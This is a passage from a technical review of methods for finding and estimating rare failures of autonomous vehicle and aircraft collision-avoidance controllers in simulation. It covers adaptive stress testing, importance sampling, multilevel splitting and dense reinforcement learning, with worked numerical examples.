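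Multiplying the probabilities of two events gives the probability of both only if the events are independent. A pedestrian who is late for a train both steps off early and walks fast, so the true probability of the combination may be well above the product. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent given the state, so in a model of this kind the state needs to include whether the pedestrian is in a hurry.

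Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. This bound applies to each single path but does little to limit their combined probability. A thousand variants of another failure, each a tenth as likely as the most likely one, would together occur a hundred times as often. Estimating a failure rate therefore requires different methods.

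### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node of the tree is a partly completed episode, and each branch is a choice of disturbances for the next step. From a node s, the program follows the branch x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q is the average total reward that has followed that branch so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, and N(s, x) is the number of times the program has taken the branch. The square root is large for branches that the program has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the weight of this term. When the program reaches a new node, it finishes the episode with random disturbances and uses the result to update Q for each branch it took to get there.

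Disturbances are continuous, so a node could have infinitely many branches, and without a limit the program would never visit any of them twice. It therefore adds a branch only while the node has fewer than k N(s)^α branches, where N(s) is the number of visits to the node. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which gives a node with 100 visits about 25 branches.

The FAA supplied the aircraft system as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so the researchers could not save a situation and return to it. Instead, their search chooses seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator. Each seed fixes every random event in the next step, so replaying the same list of seeds from the start reproduces the same encounter.

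Similar seeds do not produce similar behaviour, so the search cannot take a promising path and make the pedestrian turn slightly less. In a scene with two pedestrians, one seed determines both their movements and all the sensor errors, so the search cannot change one pedestrian's movements without changing the other's.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network sets each disturbance directly. The network takes in the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and outputs the average of a distribution from which the program draws the disturbances. After each batch of episodes, training shifts the network towards choices that earned more reward. In all three scenarios, deep reinforcement learning found failures with a higher total reward than tree search did, partly because the network learned not to disturb the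 sensors when sensor errors did not help.

Their claim that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search holds in only two of the three scenarios, by their own figures. In the third, it needs 800,000 steps against 1.85 million, or 43%. They also multiplied the average number of steps in a tree search by 100, to allow for the repeated runs that they thought necessary for confidence. A single tree search in the third scenario found a collision after about 18,500 steps on average.

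A network of this kind handles only one starting position. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) extended the method to a range, with the car 26 to 44 metres from the crossing and travelling at 8 to 14 metres per second. The pedestrian's position and speed also vary, making five quantities in all. Dividing each into ten intervals and training a network for every combination would require 100,000 networks. Instead, they trained a single recurrent network, which has a memory and receives the starting conditions and its own previous action. It needs no access to the simulator's internal state, because the starting conditions and the history of actions determine everything that has happened.

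### What the searches found

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They began each encounter from positions likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and let the search control how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 between three. Plain random sampling of the two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time, found none. These figures are not collision rates, because the search was steering the aircraft towards each other. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, so they do not prove the system is safe.

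Timing was the main problem in several encounters. ACAS X issued a pilot an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a later instruction to reverse came too late. With three aircraft, the search exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs to determine which aircraft climbs and which descends, and in rare cases every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then followed the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

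Other failures occurred only when a pilot dived suddenly toward a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought these failures were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive. ACAS X could guard against such dives by intervening sooner, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

Lee and colleagues used a differential version of the method to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was to replace. The same seeds drive two simulators, one for each system. The adversary earns the bonus when the system under test fails and loses it when the other system fails, so the search favors encounters that only the system under test handles badly. They ran the search from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When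 they swapped the roles, 39 paths led to a near collision only with TCAS.

Many of the ten paths from one starting position are likely close variants, so the number of starting positions, 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, is probably a fairer measure. ACAS X also did better in direct sampling of large sets of encounters, where it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%. But the search also found situations where the newer system was worse. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots unnecessary alerts but leaves them less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Developers of a driving policy could use the same method to find abilities that a retrained version has lost compared with its predecessor.

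In the pedestrian study, the car used a simple set of written rules instead of a learned policy. It followed the nearest pedestrian in the road as if she were a slow vehicle, and ignored anyone who had not yet left the kerb. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues knew that this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search would find the weakness. When a pedestrian started four metres from the centre of the lane, she needed to do almost nothing unusual to be in the car's path, and the car noticed her too late. The obvious repair is to make the car take account of pedestrians who are still off the road. In the other two scenarios, one with a pedestrian closer to the road and one with two pedestrians, the search found collisions that the researchers blamed on the pedestrians and that suggested no improvement to the car.

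### Adversaries that ignore probability

Many scenario generators ignore how likely a scenario is and reward only damage. The full objective in AdvSim, an early example, adds up collisions, departures from a human driver's path, and dangerous or uncomfortable driving. A search procedure proposes a change to a nearby vehicle's path, runs the driving system, and uses the score to choose the next proposal. The best procedure Wang and colleagues tried needed only 75 proposals per scene.

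They applied it to four driving systems and measured how often each planned a path that led to a collision within five seconds. The rate rose from 8.5% in the original scenes to 32.0% in the altered ones for a system called P3, and from 14.5% to 42.2% for another called NMP. In these open-loop tests, however, the system made one five-second plan and could not revise it, and the other vehicles did not react, so some of the collisions would probably not have occurred in a real encounter.

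The altered scenes also show how much an adversarial scenario depends on the controller it was built against. In scenes built against P3, the other three systems collided in 22% to 26% of cases. But in scenes built against the weakest system, a simple imitator of human drivers, P3 collided in only 6.8% of cases, fewer than in the unaltered scenes. Engineers who test a new controller on scenes built against a different one may therefore conclude too easily that it is safe.

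More recent generators run in closed loop but often keep the same kind of objective. Two of them, CAT and SEAL, choose adversary behaviour that comes close to the car or forces it into harsh manoeuvres. Stoler and colleagues found the results too aggressive to be realistic, and built on both generators to make RCG, which chooses the behaviour differently. A neural network first learns from ordinary traffic, and then from the accident videos, to represent similar behaviours as nearby points. For each new scene, another network proposes 32 paths for the adversary. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the car and selects the one that most resembles known unsafe behaviour. In one scene, SEAL's adversary merged straight into the car, while RCG produced a near miss.

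Training driving policies against RCG's adversaries raised their average success rate on test drives from 36.8% to 40.4% when RCG replaced CAT's objective, and from 39.8% to 42.8% when it replaced SEAL's. Stoler and colleagues summarise these gains as a 9.2% improvement, which is relative. The crash rate hardly changed, and most of the gain came from policies leaving the road less often. This suggests that exaggerated adversaries had taught the policies to swerve too hard, and is weaker evidence that RCG made them better at avoiding collisions.

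RCG can favour behaviour that resembles real crashes, but it doesn't estimate how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary traffic. Where no probability model exists, human judgement can also guide the search. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) had people label simulated highway situations as dangerous or safe, and trained a network to predict the labels. Their adversary controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and received a higher reward for situations the network classified as dangerous. When the network's prediction was uncertain, the reward depended more on the distance to the vehicle ahead. In one test, this method raised the median share of time that a failed episode spent in an unsafe state, as defined by a separate set of driving rules, from 21% to 32%. The failures it found were more dangerous by this measure,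 but not necessarily likely.

### Unavoidable crashes and repeated failures

Even with a probability term, a search may return crashes that no controller could have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) saw this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* when they tested two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. They asked for 25 failures, and in all 25 a pedestrian walked too close to the leading car, typically after it had stopped.

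One fix is to change what counts as a failure. Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that specify safe distances and how a driver must respond when the distance becomes too small. They counted a collision only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen fraction of the episode. In a test with one pedestrian, the ordinary search mostly found collisions in which the car had behaved properly. With the new definition, the car had broken the rules in every collision the search found, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time. In one, sensor errors led the car to drive into the pedestrian without braking.

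Checking whether the car was to blame for a crash does not fully establish whether the crash was avoidable. Corso and colleagues used rules that apply only once the situation becomes dangerous. A car that brakes correctly from that moment may not be blamed, even though a policy that slowed down earlier would have stopped in time. Running the same scenario with a cautious reference policy would reveal this, and developers need such a check anyway before training on the scenarios.

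To deal with repetition, Corso and colleagues pay the adversary for novelty. They divide each trajectory into the same number of segments, measure the average distance between matching segments, and add a reward that grows with the distance from the failures already found. The search again returned 25 failures, but of three types:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for novelty |
|---|---|---|
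| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving, compared with none before. But most were still of the unhelpful type, because this experiment did not include the rules about blame. Rewarding distance between trajectories also doesn't guarantee that the failures have different causes, and the more the reward favours novelty, the less it favours likely failures.

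### Simulator artefacts and cost

The simulator may also cause a failure. If it updates positions only every half-second, a pedestrian can jump from the kerb to the front of the car between two steps, leaving the controller no chance to react. A more detailed simulator avoids many such artefacts, but each step takes longer to compute, and a search may need tens of thousands of steps.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first search for failures in a low-fidelity simulator, which takes less compute, and then try to reproduce each one in a detailed simulator. They start the detailed simulation ten steps before the end of the low-fidelity episode and train the adversary to cause a failure. Once it succeeds, they move the start four steps back and train again, until they reach the beginning. The adversary may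 depart from the original path, so it can find a similar failure even if the exact one doesn't occur in the detailed simulator. If five successive moves produce no failure, they reject the original as an artefact. Because the first attempts are short, rejecting an artefact often takes little compute.

They tried this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with four kinds of difference between the simulators:

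| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Detailed steps after the cheap search | Detailed steps without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| All values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No smoothing of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Simple perception instead of a simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

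In the first three cases, the total number of steps went up, so the method saves time only if steps in the less detailed simulator are much faster, as they often are. In DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from the chip maker Nvidia, 4,060 steps took ten hours. At that pace, 135,000 steps would take about two weeks.

Starting the detailed search with the adversary already trained in the less detailed simulator reduced the steps further, to fewer than 3,000 in two cases. But Koren and colleagues also saw the trained adversary find no failures where a new one did, possibly because the trained one no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the trained adversary first and training a new one if it fails.

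A search that starts from failures found in the simpler simulator is less likely to find those that occur only in the detailed one, such as a laser scanner losing track of a pedestrian behind a signpost. Koren and colleagues accept this because they want instructive examples, not an estimate of the total probability of failure. Developers can find more of these failures by reserving some computing time for searches that begin in the detailed simulator. Even a failure confirmed there might not happen on a road, since both simulators may share an error.

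### Sorting the failures by cause

A search may return hundreds of failures with only a few causes. Lee and colleagues grouped theirs by hand into categories such as crossing in altitude during the pilot's delay, turning at a high rate, and manoeuvring against the instruction. They found that a near collision rarely had a single cause. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude at the wrong moment, but they were also turning towards each other, and one had changed its rate of climb twice before receiving any instruction.

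In simulation, engineers can separate such factors by replaying a failure and changing one thing at a time. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who steps off the kerb early, walks fast, and appears half a metre too far back in the sensor data. If the collision still occurs without the sensor error, better sensors won't prevent it, and the engineers should look at how the policy responds to pedestrians. If removing any one of the three deviations prevents the collision, the policy has too little margin for small deviations that coincide, and fixing only the sensor would leave it vulnerable to other combinations.

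## Turning failures found under stress into a failure rate

Sorting failures by cause shows engineers what to repair, but neither that nor the share of stress scenarios a car fails shows how often it would crash in use. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe on prepared scenarios in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. It crashed in 46% of the runs in which another vehicle merged into the roundabout, and in none of those in which a vehicle cut in ahead of it. The researchers had left out cases that need little or no reaction and placed the rest most densely where avoiding a collision is hardest. The 46% depends on that selection and spacing, so it doesn't estimate how often the software would crash during merges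 on a real roundabout.

A controller's failure rate in use is the share of ordinary scenarios in which it fails. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines it as the probability, under standard traffic conditions, that a measure of safety falls below a threshold. The measure might be the time left before a collision if nobody changes course.

### Importance sampling

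Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in use, and let f(x) be 1 if the policy fails in it and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x) f(x).

Plain simulation draws n scenarios from P and divides the number of failures by n. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of the true failure rate p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). For small p this is almost exactly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or about 10⁸ trips if the policy fails on one trip in a million. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) uses the same formula to calculate that estimating a failure probability of 0.001 with a relative error of 1% takes 10⁷ samples.

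Engineers can instead draw scenarios from another distribution, q, in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x) changes nothing:

p = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is now an average over scenarios drawn from q, with each failure multiplied by its importance weight, W(x) = P(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by n. It is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals p, if q gives nonzero probability to every scenario in which the policy could fail in use.

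Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits 1% of these pedestrians and never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁶ per trip. Now suppose engineers make a pedestrian step out on one simulated trip in ten and change nothing else. Each trip where a pedestrian steps out then has a weight of 10⁻⁴/10⁻¹, or 0.001. In 100,000 trips, about 10,000 pedestrians step out and the car hits about 100 of them. The raw failure rate is 0.1%, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.001/100,000, or 10⁻⁶. This estimate rests on about 100 equally weighted failures, so its relative standard error is 10%. Plain simulation would take a thousand times as many trips to reach the same precision.

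The ideal q contains only failures, in the same proportions as in use. Every weight would then equal p, and a single trip would give the exact answer. But Gao and Karniadakis (2025) point out in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* that constructing this distribution requires already knowing p. Practical methods approximate it in rounds, by drawing scenarios, fitting a new distribution to those that came closest to failure, and drawing again from that distribution.

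Long episodes make the approximation harder. An episode's weight is the product of its steps' weights, so small mismatches between P and q accumulate. If each step raises the average squared weight by only 10%, 100 steps multiply it by almost 14,000, and a few episodes with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng blame the resulting variance for limiting many existing approaches to short scenes with few road users. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets q depend on the state of the simulation, so q can exaggerate a pedestrian's movements near the car and leave them unchanged elsewhere. On four test systems, this method gave more accurate estimates than plain simulation and earlier importance samplers.

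### A failure that the test seldom includes

Now suppose the policy also drives into a parked trailer on one trip in a million, when nobody steps out. The true failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The engineers don't know about this fault and run the same 100,000 trips. Nobody steps out on about 90,000 of them, so the expected number of trailer crashes is 0.09, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.09), or 91%. If they see none, they report a rate of about 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 10%. That is half the true rate, and they have no reason to doubt it from the data.

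In most of the remaining cases, the engineers see exactly one trailer crash. The crash's weight is 0.9999/0.9, or 1.11, more than a thousand times that of a pedestrian collision, so the estimate jumps to about 12 × 10⁻⁶, six times the true rate. The estimate is still exactly right when averaged over all possible tests, but a single test can be far off. The estimate's true standard error is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 33 times the figure the engineers would usually report.

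Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a theorem about a case of this kind, which they call the "perils of under-estimation". A system fails when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, and the engineers centre their test distribution on the high failures. If the limits are four standard deviations above and below the average, a low failure requires a draw eight standard deviations from the centre of the test distribution, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. In practice, the tests never produce a low failure, so the estimate converges on half the true rate with a small observed error.

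This is also a reason adaptive stress testing, which looks for the single most likely failure, doesn't by itself supply a good test distribution. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that efficient estimation often needs a distribution with several peaks, but maximising a reward does not.

A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the test scenarios from the ordinary distribution, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does. If that share is a tenth, q(x) is never less than P(x)/10, so no weight can exceed 10. Gao and Karniadakis mix in a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution would, and reduce its share as the search proceeds. These precautions matter because, as *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*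 (2026) reports, classical importance samplers "frequently fail catastrophically" due to extremely large or infinite variance.

But the trailer example already has this safeguard. Nine trips in ten are ordinary, and no weight exceeds 1.11. The engineers miss the fault because 90,000 ordinary trips are too few to show a crash that happens once in a million. They can still use those trips to bound the failure rate when nobody steps out. By the rule of three, 90,000 trips without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3/90,000, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is 33 times the rate they were about to publish.

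Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate. They train a neural network on a first batch of scenarios to mark out a region that contains every failure, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region. If the network is poor, the region is too large and the bound is loose but still valid. This guarantee assumes, roughly, that making a failing scenario harsher never makes it safe. A policy that slows down in heavy rain but not on a dry road can violate this assumption.

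### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling, at least in its simple form, obliges engineers to choose a hazard before the test. Multilevel splitting, which *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, does not. It needs only a score that falls as a trip comes closer to failure, such as the smallest gap, g, between the car and anything it might hit. The method breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones, using a series of shrinking gaps L₁, L₂ and so on:

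P(failure) = P(g < L₁) × P(g < L₂ | g < L₁) × … × P(failure | g < L_{K−1}).

The vertical bar means "given that". In the adaptive version that *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies to driving policies, engineers don't have to choose the gaps, only the fraction of trips to discard in each round. Suppose they discard 90%. The program works as follows:

1. It runs N ordinary trips, ranks them by smallest gap, and keeps the closest tenth. The gap at the cut-off becomes L₁, so the first probability is 0.1.
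2. It copies the survivors until there are N trips again, redraws some of the random events in each copy, and rejects any change that takes the gap back above L₁. After enough changes, the N trips are a sample of ordinary trips that happen to come within L₁ of a collision.
3. It repeats the ranking, discarding and copying until the remaining trips include enough real failures to count.

With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, this takes about six rounds, because 0.1⁶ is 10⁻⁶. If the N trips in each round were independent, the squared relative error would be about 6 × 9/N. A relative standard error of 10% would then require 5,400 trips per round, or 32,400 in all, compared with 10⁸ for plain simulation. In practice, the method needs more simulation than this because copies of the same trip resemble one another and the program has to vary them many times.

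*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) replaces the gap with a score for how close a drive comes to breaking a safety rule, written in a formal logic that can express conditions over time. It reports better results than plain simulation or importance sampling.

Engineers no longer have to choose a hazard, but they still have to choose a score, and they can get it wrong in the same way. If the score measures only the gap to pedestrians, trips that end in a crash with the trailer will not rank as dangerous. Measuring the gap to every object may not help much, since cars routinely pass parked trailers with a metre to spare. The program may therefore discard every trip that could have led to a trailer crash in an early round, and later rounds only vary the trips it kept. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can then underestimate the rate, again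 without any visible sign.

### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), the Michigan work on adversarial traffic that Bates describes, Feng, Sun and colleagues try to make importance sampling practical for whole drives in traffic. They start from a traffic model fitted to large recordings of real driving. Every tenth of a second, the model gives each background vehicle a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. The adversary changes these probabilities only at dangerous moments, when it picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and raises the probability of one hostile manoeuvre. At every other step the weight is exactly 1, so the product of the weights varies far less than if the adversary interfered all the time.

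A neural network learns how far to raise that probability. Its reward is zero for an episode without a crash and negative for an episode with one, and the penalty grows with the crash's importance weight. Maximising this reward minimises the variance of the estimate. But the curse of rarity applies here too, so ordinary reinforcement learning fails.

Feng and colleagues therefore remove uncritical states from the training data. A state is uncritical if nothing the background vehicles do in it would change the expected outcome, such as the probability of a crash. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cuts in and forces the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changes lanes and causes the collision. Training skips the 28 steps in between and connects the two dangerous moments directly. In practice, a formula flags a state as critical if a crash is possible within about a second,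 and it is meant to err toward including too many states. In a separate experiment aimed only at causing crashes, this filter removed 99.3% of all steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data did not.

Removing these states does not bias the training, for a reason that takes one line. The gradient for an action is the action's value multiplied by ∇π/π, the relative change in its probability π. If every action in a state has the same value v, the average over actions is

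Σ π × v × (∇π/π) = v × ∇(Σ π) = v × ∇1 = 0,

since the probabilities always add up to 1. An uncritical state thus contributes only noise.

The crash rate is unbiased because the test still includes the uncritical states, with traffic behaving normally in them, and Feng and colleagues multiply every crash by its importance weight. They also keep the probability of the hostile manoeuvre between 0.001 and 0.999 so that ordinary manoeuvres remain possible. If the filter wrongly removed a critical state from training, the adversary would be less efficient, but the weights would still be correct.

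Even so, one of Feng and colleagues' tests underestimated the crash rate, much as in the trailer example, although its estimate was unbiased in theory. They had trained the network on episodes it had generated itself, so it could improve its reward by avoiding crashes with large weights, which then seldom appeared in the data. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chose the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

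In the basic simulation, a car drives 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of tests in ordinary traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ of tests in adversarial traffic. The weighted rates from adversarial traffic agreed with the rates from ordinary traffic, within the precision of the test, for each type of crash and for near misses. A 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30% required 190 million tests in ordinary traffic and an average of 91,000 in adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

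Crashes had become 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of tests needed fell only by a factor of 2,100 because the crashes have unequal weights. The 91,000 tests contain about 290 crashes, which together give only the precision of about 30 equally weighted ones.

The saving in testing was similar at a busy German roundabout, and about 940-fold on 25-kilometre drives. It was also about a thousandfold for a driving model that the adversary had not trained against. These figures exclude the adversary's training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

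Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running an earlier version of Autoware, on a 4-kilometre highway loop and at Mcity. The surrounding vehicles were virtual, and the car received their positions by radio. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, about 100,000 times fewer than plain testing would need. The researchers had simplified the traffic model for these trials because, with the full model, even the accelerated test would have taken around 10,000 laps. The trials show that the method can run on a track with a real car, but the crash rates are for the simplified traffic.

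Michigan Engineering's announcement, *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, also gives the 99.99% saving that Bates reports, which is a factor of ten thousand, but the factor in its headline is one thousand. The simulations with realistic traffic support the headline figure. Their results would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 130,000 and 290,000.

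### A crash rate for Autoware

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, proposes a safety test for outside assessors that uses this approach. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, the program multiplies the probability that a driver would make it by the chance that it would cause a crash. It adds up the results for each vehicle and interferes with the vehicle that has the highest total. The assessors don't know how the car under test will react, so they use a model of human driving to estimate the chance of a crash. A poor model makes the test slower but doesn't bias it, as long as no possible crash gets a probability of zero.

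In Part II, about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, which took 936 hours, gave Autoware.Universe a crash rate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile. The rate for human drivers in Michigan is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, about a thousand times lower.

Importance sampling was hardly necessary for Autoware.Universe, though, because it crashed once every 330 miles. Plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver. The 2023 simulations had a rate equivalent to about 6 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile, so they are better evidence that the method works when crashes are rare.

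### What the rate depends on

Every method here takes the probabilities of ordinary traffic as given. If a method assumes that pedestrians step out on one trip in 10,000 but they actually do so on two, the true rate of pedestrian collisions is twice the estimate, yet the reported error bar is still 10%. Simulating more trips would narrow the error bar without correcting the estimate.

To get these probabilities right, Liu and colleagues model human error. At every step, each simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. The simulated drivers then crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. The match is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because the researchers tuned the model to crash data.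 It is also little evidence about situations that people handle easily and a driverless car does not.

Sometimes P does not describe how often a controller meets each scenario in use. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance sampling to evaluate a controller for the Go2, a walking robot. The controller fails in about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ of its episodes. That rate applies when scenarios are drawn uniformly, so a robot that meets some scenarios more often than others could fail at a quite different rate.

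Weights also can't correct for events that the simulator never produces. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware.Universe the true positions of all other vehicles, bypassing the software that interprets camera and laser data. Its crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by perception errors, and would probably be higher with real sensors. The researchers acknowledge this gap and say that reproducing human driving over long periods also remains difficult.

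The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Of the three faults that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, two left the car stopped in the road. In one, it got stuck while replanning its path through a small roundabout. In the other, it stopped in an intersection to yield to a vehicle that was facing a red light. Such stoppages don't count towards the crash rate, so an assessor should report them separately, along with the type and severity of each crash. Liu and colleagues grade severity by the difference in speed at impact, from below 5 mph to above 15 mph.

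It also helps to state the effective number of failures, which is the square of the sum of their weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. With 100 equally weighted pedestrian collisions, it is 100. If the test also happens to include one trailer crash, it falls to 1.2, a clear sign that the estimate depends almost entirely on one event. In the 91% of tests without a trailer crash, it stays at about 100 and gives no warning, so the assessor must also report the bound for trips without the hazard. For the pedestrian example, the figures would be these:

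| Reported beside the rate of 10⁻⁶ | Value |
|---|---|
| Trips run, and failures before weighting | 100,000 and 100 |
| Effective number of failures | 100 |
| Assumed frequency of pedestrians stepping out | 1 in 10,000 trips; doubling it doubles the rate |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate when nobody steps out | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

To bring that last bound down to 10⁻⁶, the engineers would have to run three million trips on which nobody steps out, without a failure. If the trailer fault exists, they would have a 95% chance of finding it in those trips. That is 30 times as many trips as the original test used, but only 3% of the 10⁸ that plain simulation needs.

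## Training the controller on the scenarios where it failed

If the engineers run those three million trips, find the trailer crash, add it to the training data and train as before, the policy will hardly change, because the crash is one sample in three million. The proof of Liu and Feng's theorem on the curse of rarity helps show which remedies can work.

### What ordinary trips teach

Let Y be the gradient of a single network parameter for one sample, and let a fraction 10⁻ʳ of the samples be dangerous. Training needs μ, the expected value of Y, and the program estimates it by averaging n samples. Alternatively, the program can count every ordinary sample as zero and still divide by n. The theorem compares these estimates under the condition

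E[Y · 1_A] = 0,

where 1_A equals 1 for an ordinary sample and 0 for a dangerous one. The condition means that the gradients of ordinary samples cancel out on average, so both estimates have the expected value μ. With 1_B equal to 1 for a dangerous sample and 0 for an ordinary one, their variances are

- (E[Y²] − μ²)/n if the program uses all the samples;
- (E[Y² · 1_B] − μ²)/n if it uses only the dangerous ones.

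If gradients are typically as large in dangerous samples as in ordinary ones, then E[Y² · 1_B] equals 10⁻ʳ × E[Y²], and discarding the ordinary samples cuts the variance by a factor of at least 10ʳ. Liu and Feng expect this assumption to hold best at the start of training, when the parameters are close to random. Later, a policy that handles ordinary traffic well may get only small gradients from it, so discarding those samples would reduce the variance less.

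Discarding ordinary samples doesn't increase the number of dangerous ones, though. Under the theorem's condition, μ comes entirely from the dangerous samples, so it shrinks as they become rarer, and the noise has to shrink too for the estimate to stay usable. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000, and 100 such trips would give a usable estimate of the gradient. A program that draws trips at their ordinary frequencies and discards the uneventful ones needs about a million trips to collect those 100. If it keeps the uneventful trips, it needs roughly 10 billion, because they add noise but no signal. Filtering therefore reduces the number of trips needed by a factor of 10,000. To reduce it by another factor of 10,000, engineers have to produce the hazards directly, which a simulator lets them do.

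The theorem's condition fails for a driving policy, which learns mostly from ordinary trips how to make progress and keep its passengers comfortable. Suppose training adjusts only the car's speed as it passes a pedestrian at the kerb. When she stays there, an extra 1 km/h adds 1 point for progress. On the one trip in 10,000 when she steps out, it subtracts 5,000 points on average, because a collision becomes more likely and more severe. Averaged over all trips, the extra speed adds about 1 point and subtracts 0.5, so the car should go slightly faster. If training discards the ordinary trips, it counts only the loss and slows the car down.

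Liu and Feng say that the condition need not hold exactly, as long as the ordinary contribution is far smaller than the dangerous one. In this example, the ordinary contribution is twice as large as the dangerous one.

Liu and Feng also discuss remedies other than more data on rare events. People typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours and meet few emergencies in that time, so a network that generalised as well as people do might not need thousands of simulated emergencies. Engineers can also make dangerous situations less frequent, for instance with roadside sensors that detect a pedestrian before the car can. Liu and Feng caution that combining the extra sensor data adds complexity and delay, which can make the car's decisions worse.

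### Four training objectives

Engineers who do produce more hazards have to decide how much those hazards should count. Let J(θ, x) be the expected total reward of a policy with parameters θ in scenario x, and let P(x) be the probability of that scenario in use. Training can then maximise any of the following:

- **Average case:** Σ P(x) J(θ, x).
- **Worst case:** the minimum of J(θ, x) over all the scenarios that the engineers allow.
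- **Worst fraction:** E[J(θ, x) | J(θ, x) ≤ q_α], where q_α is the reward that the policy falls below in a fraction α of scenarios. This is the average over the worst 1%, say, and in finance it goes by the name of conditional value at risk.
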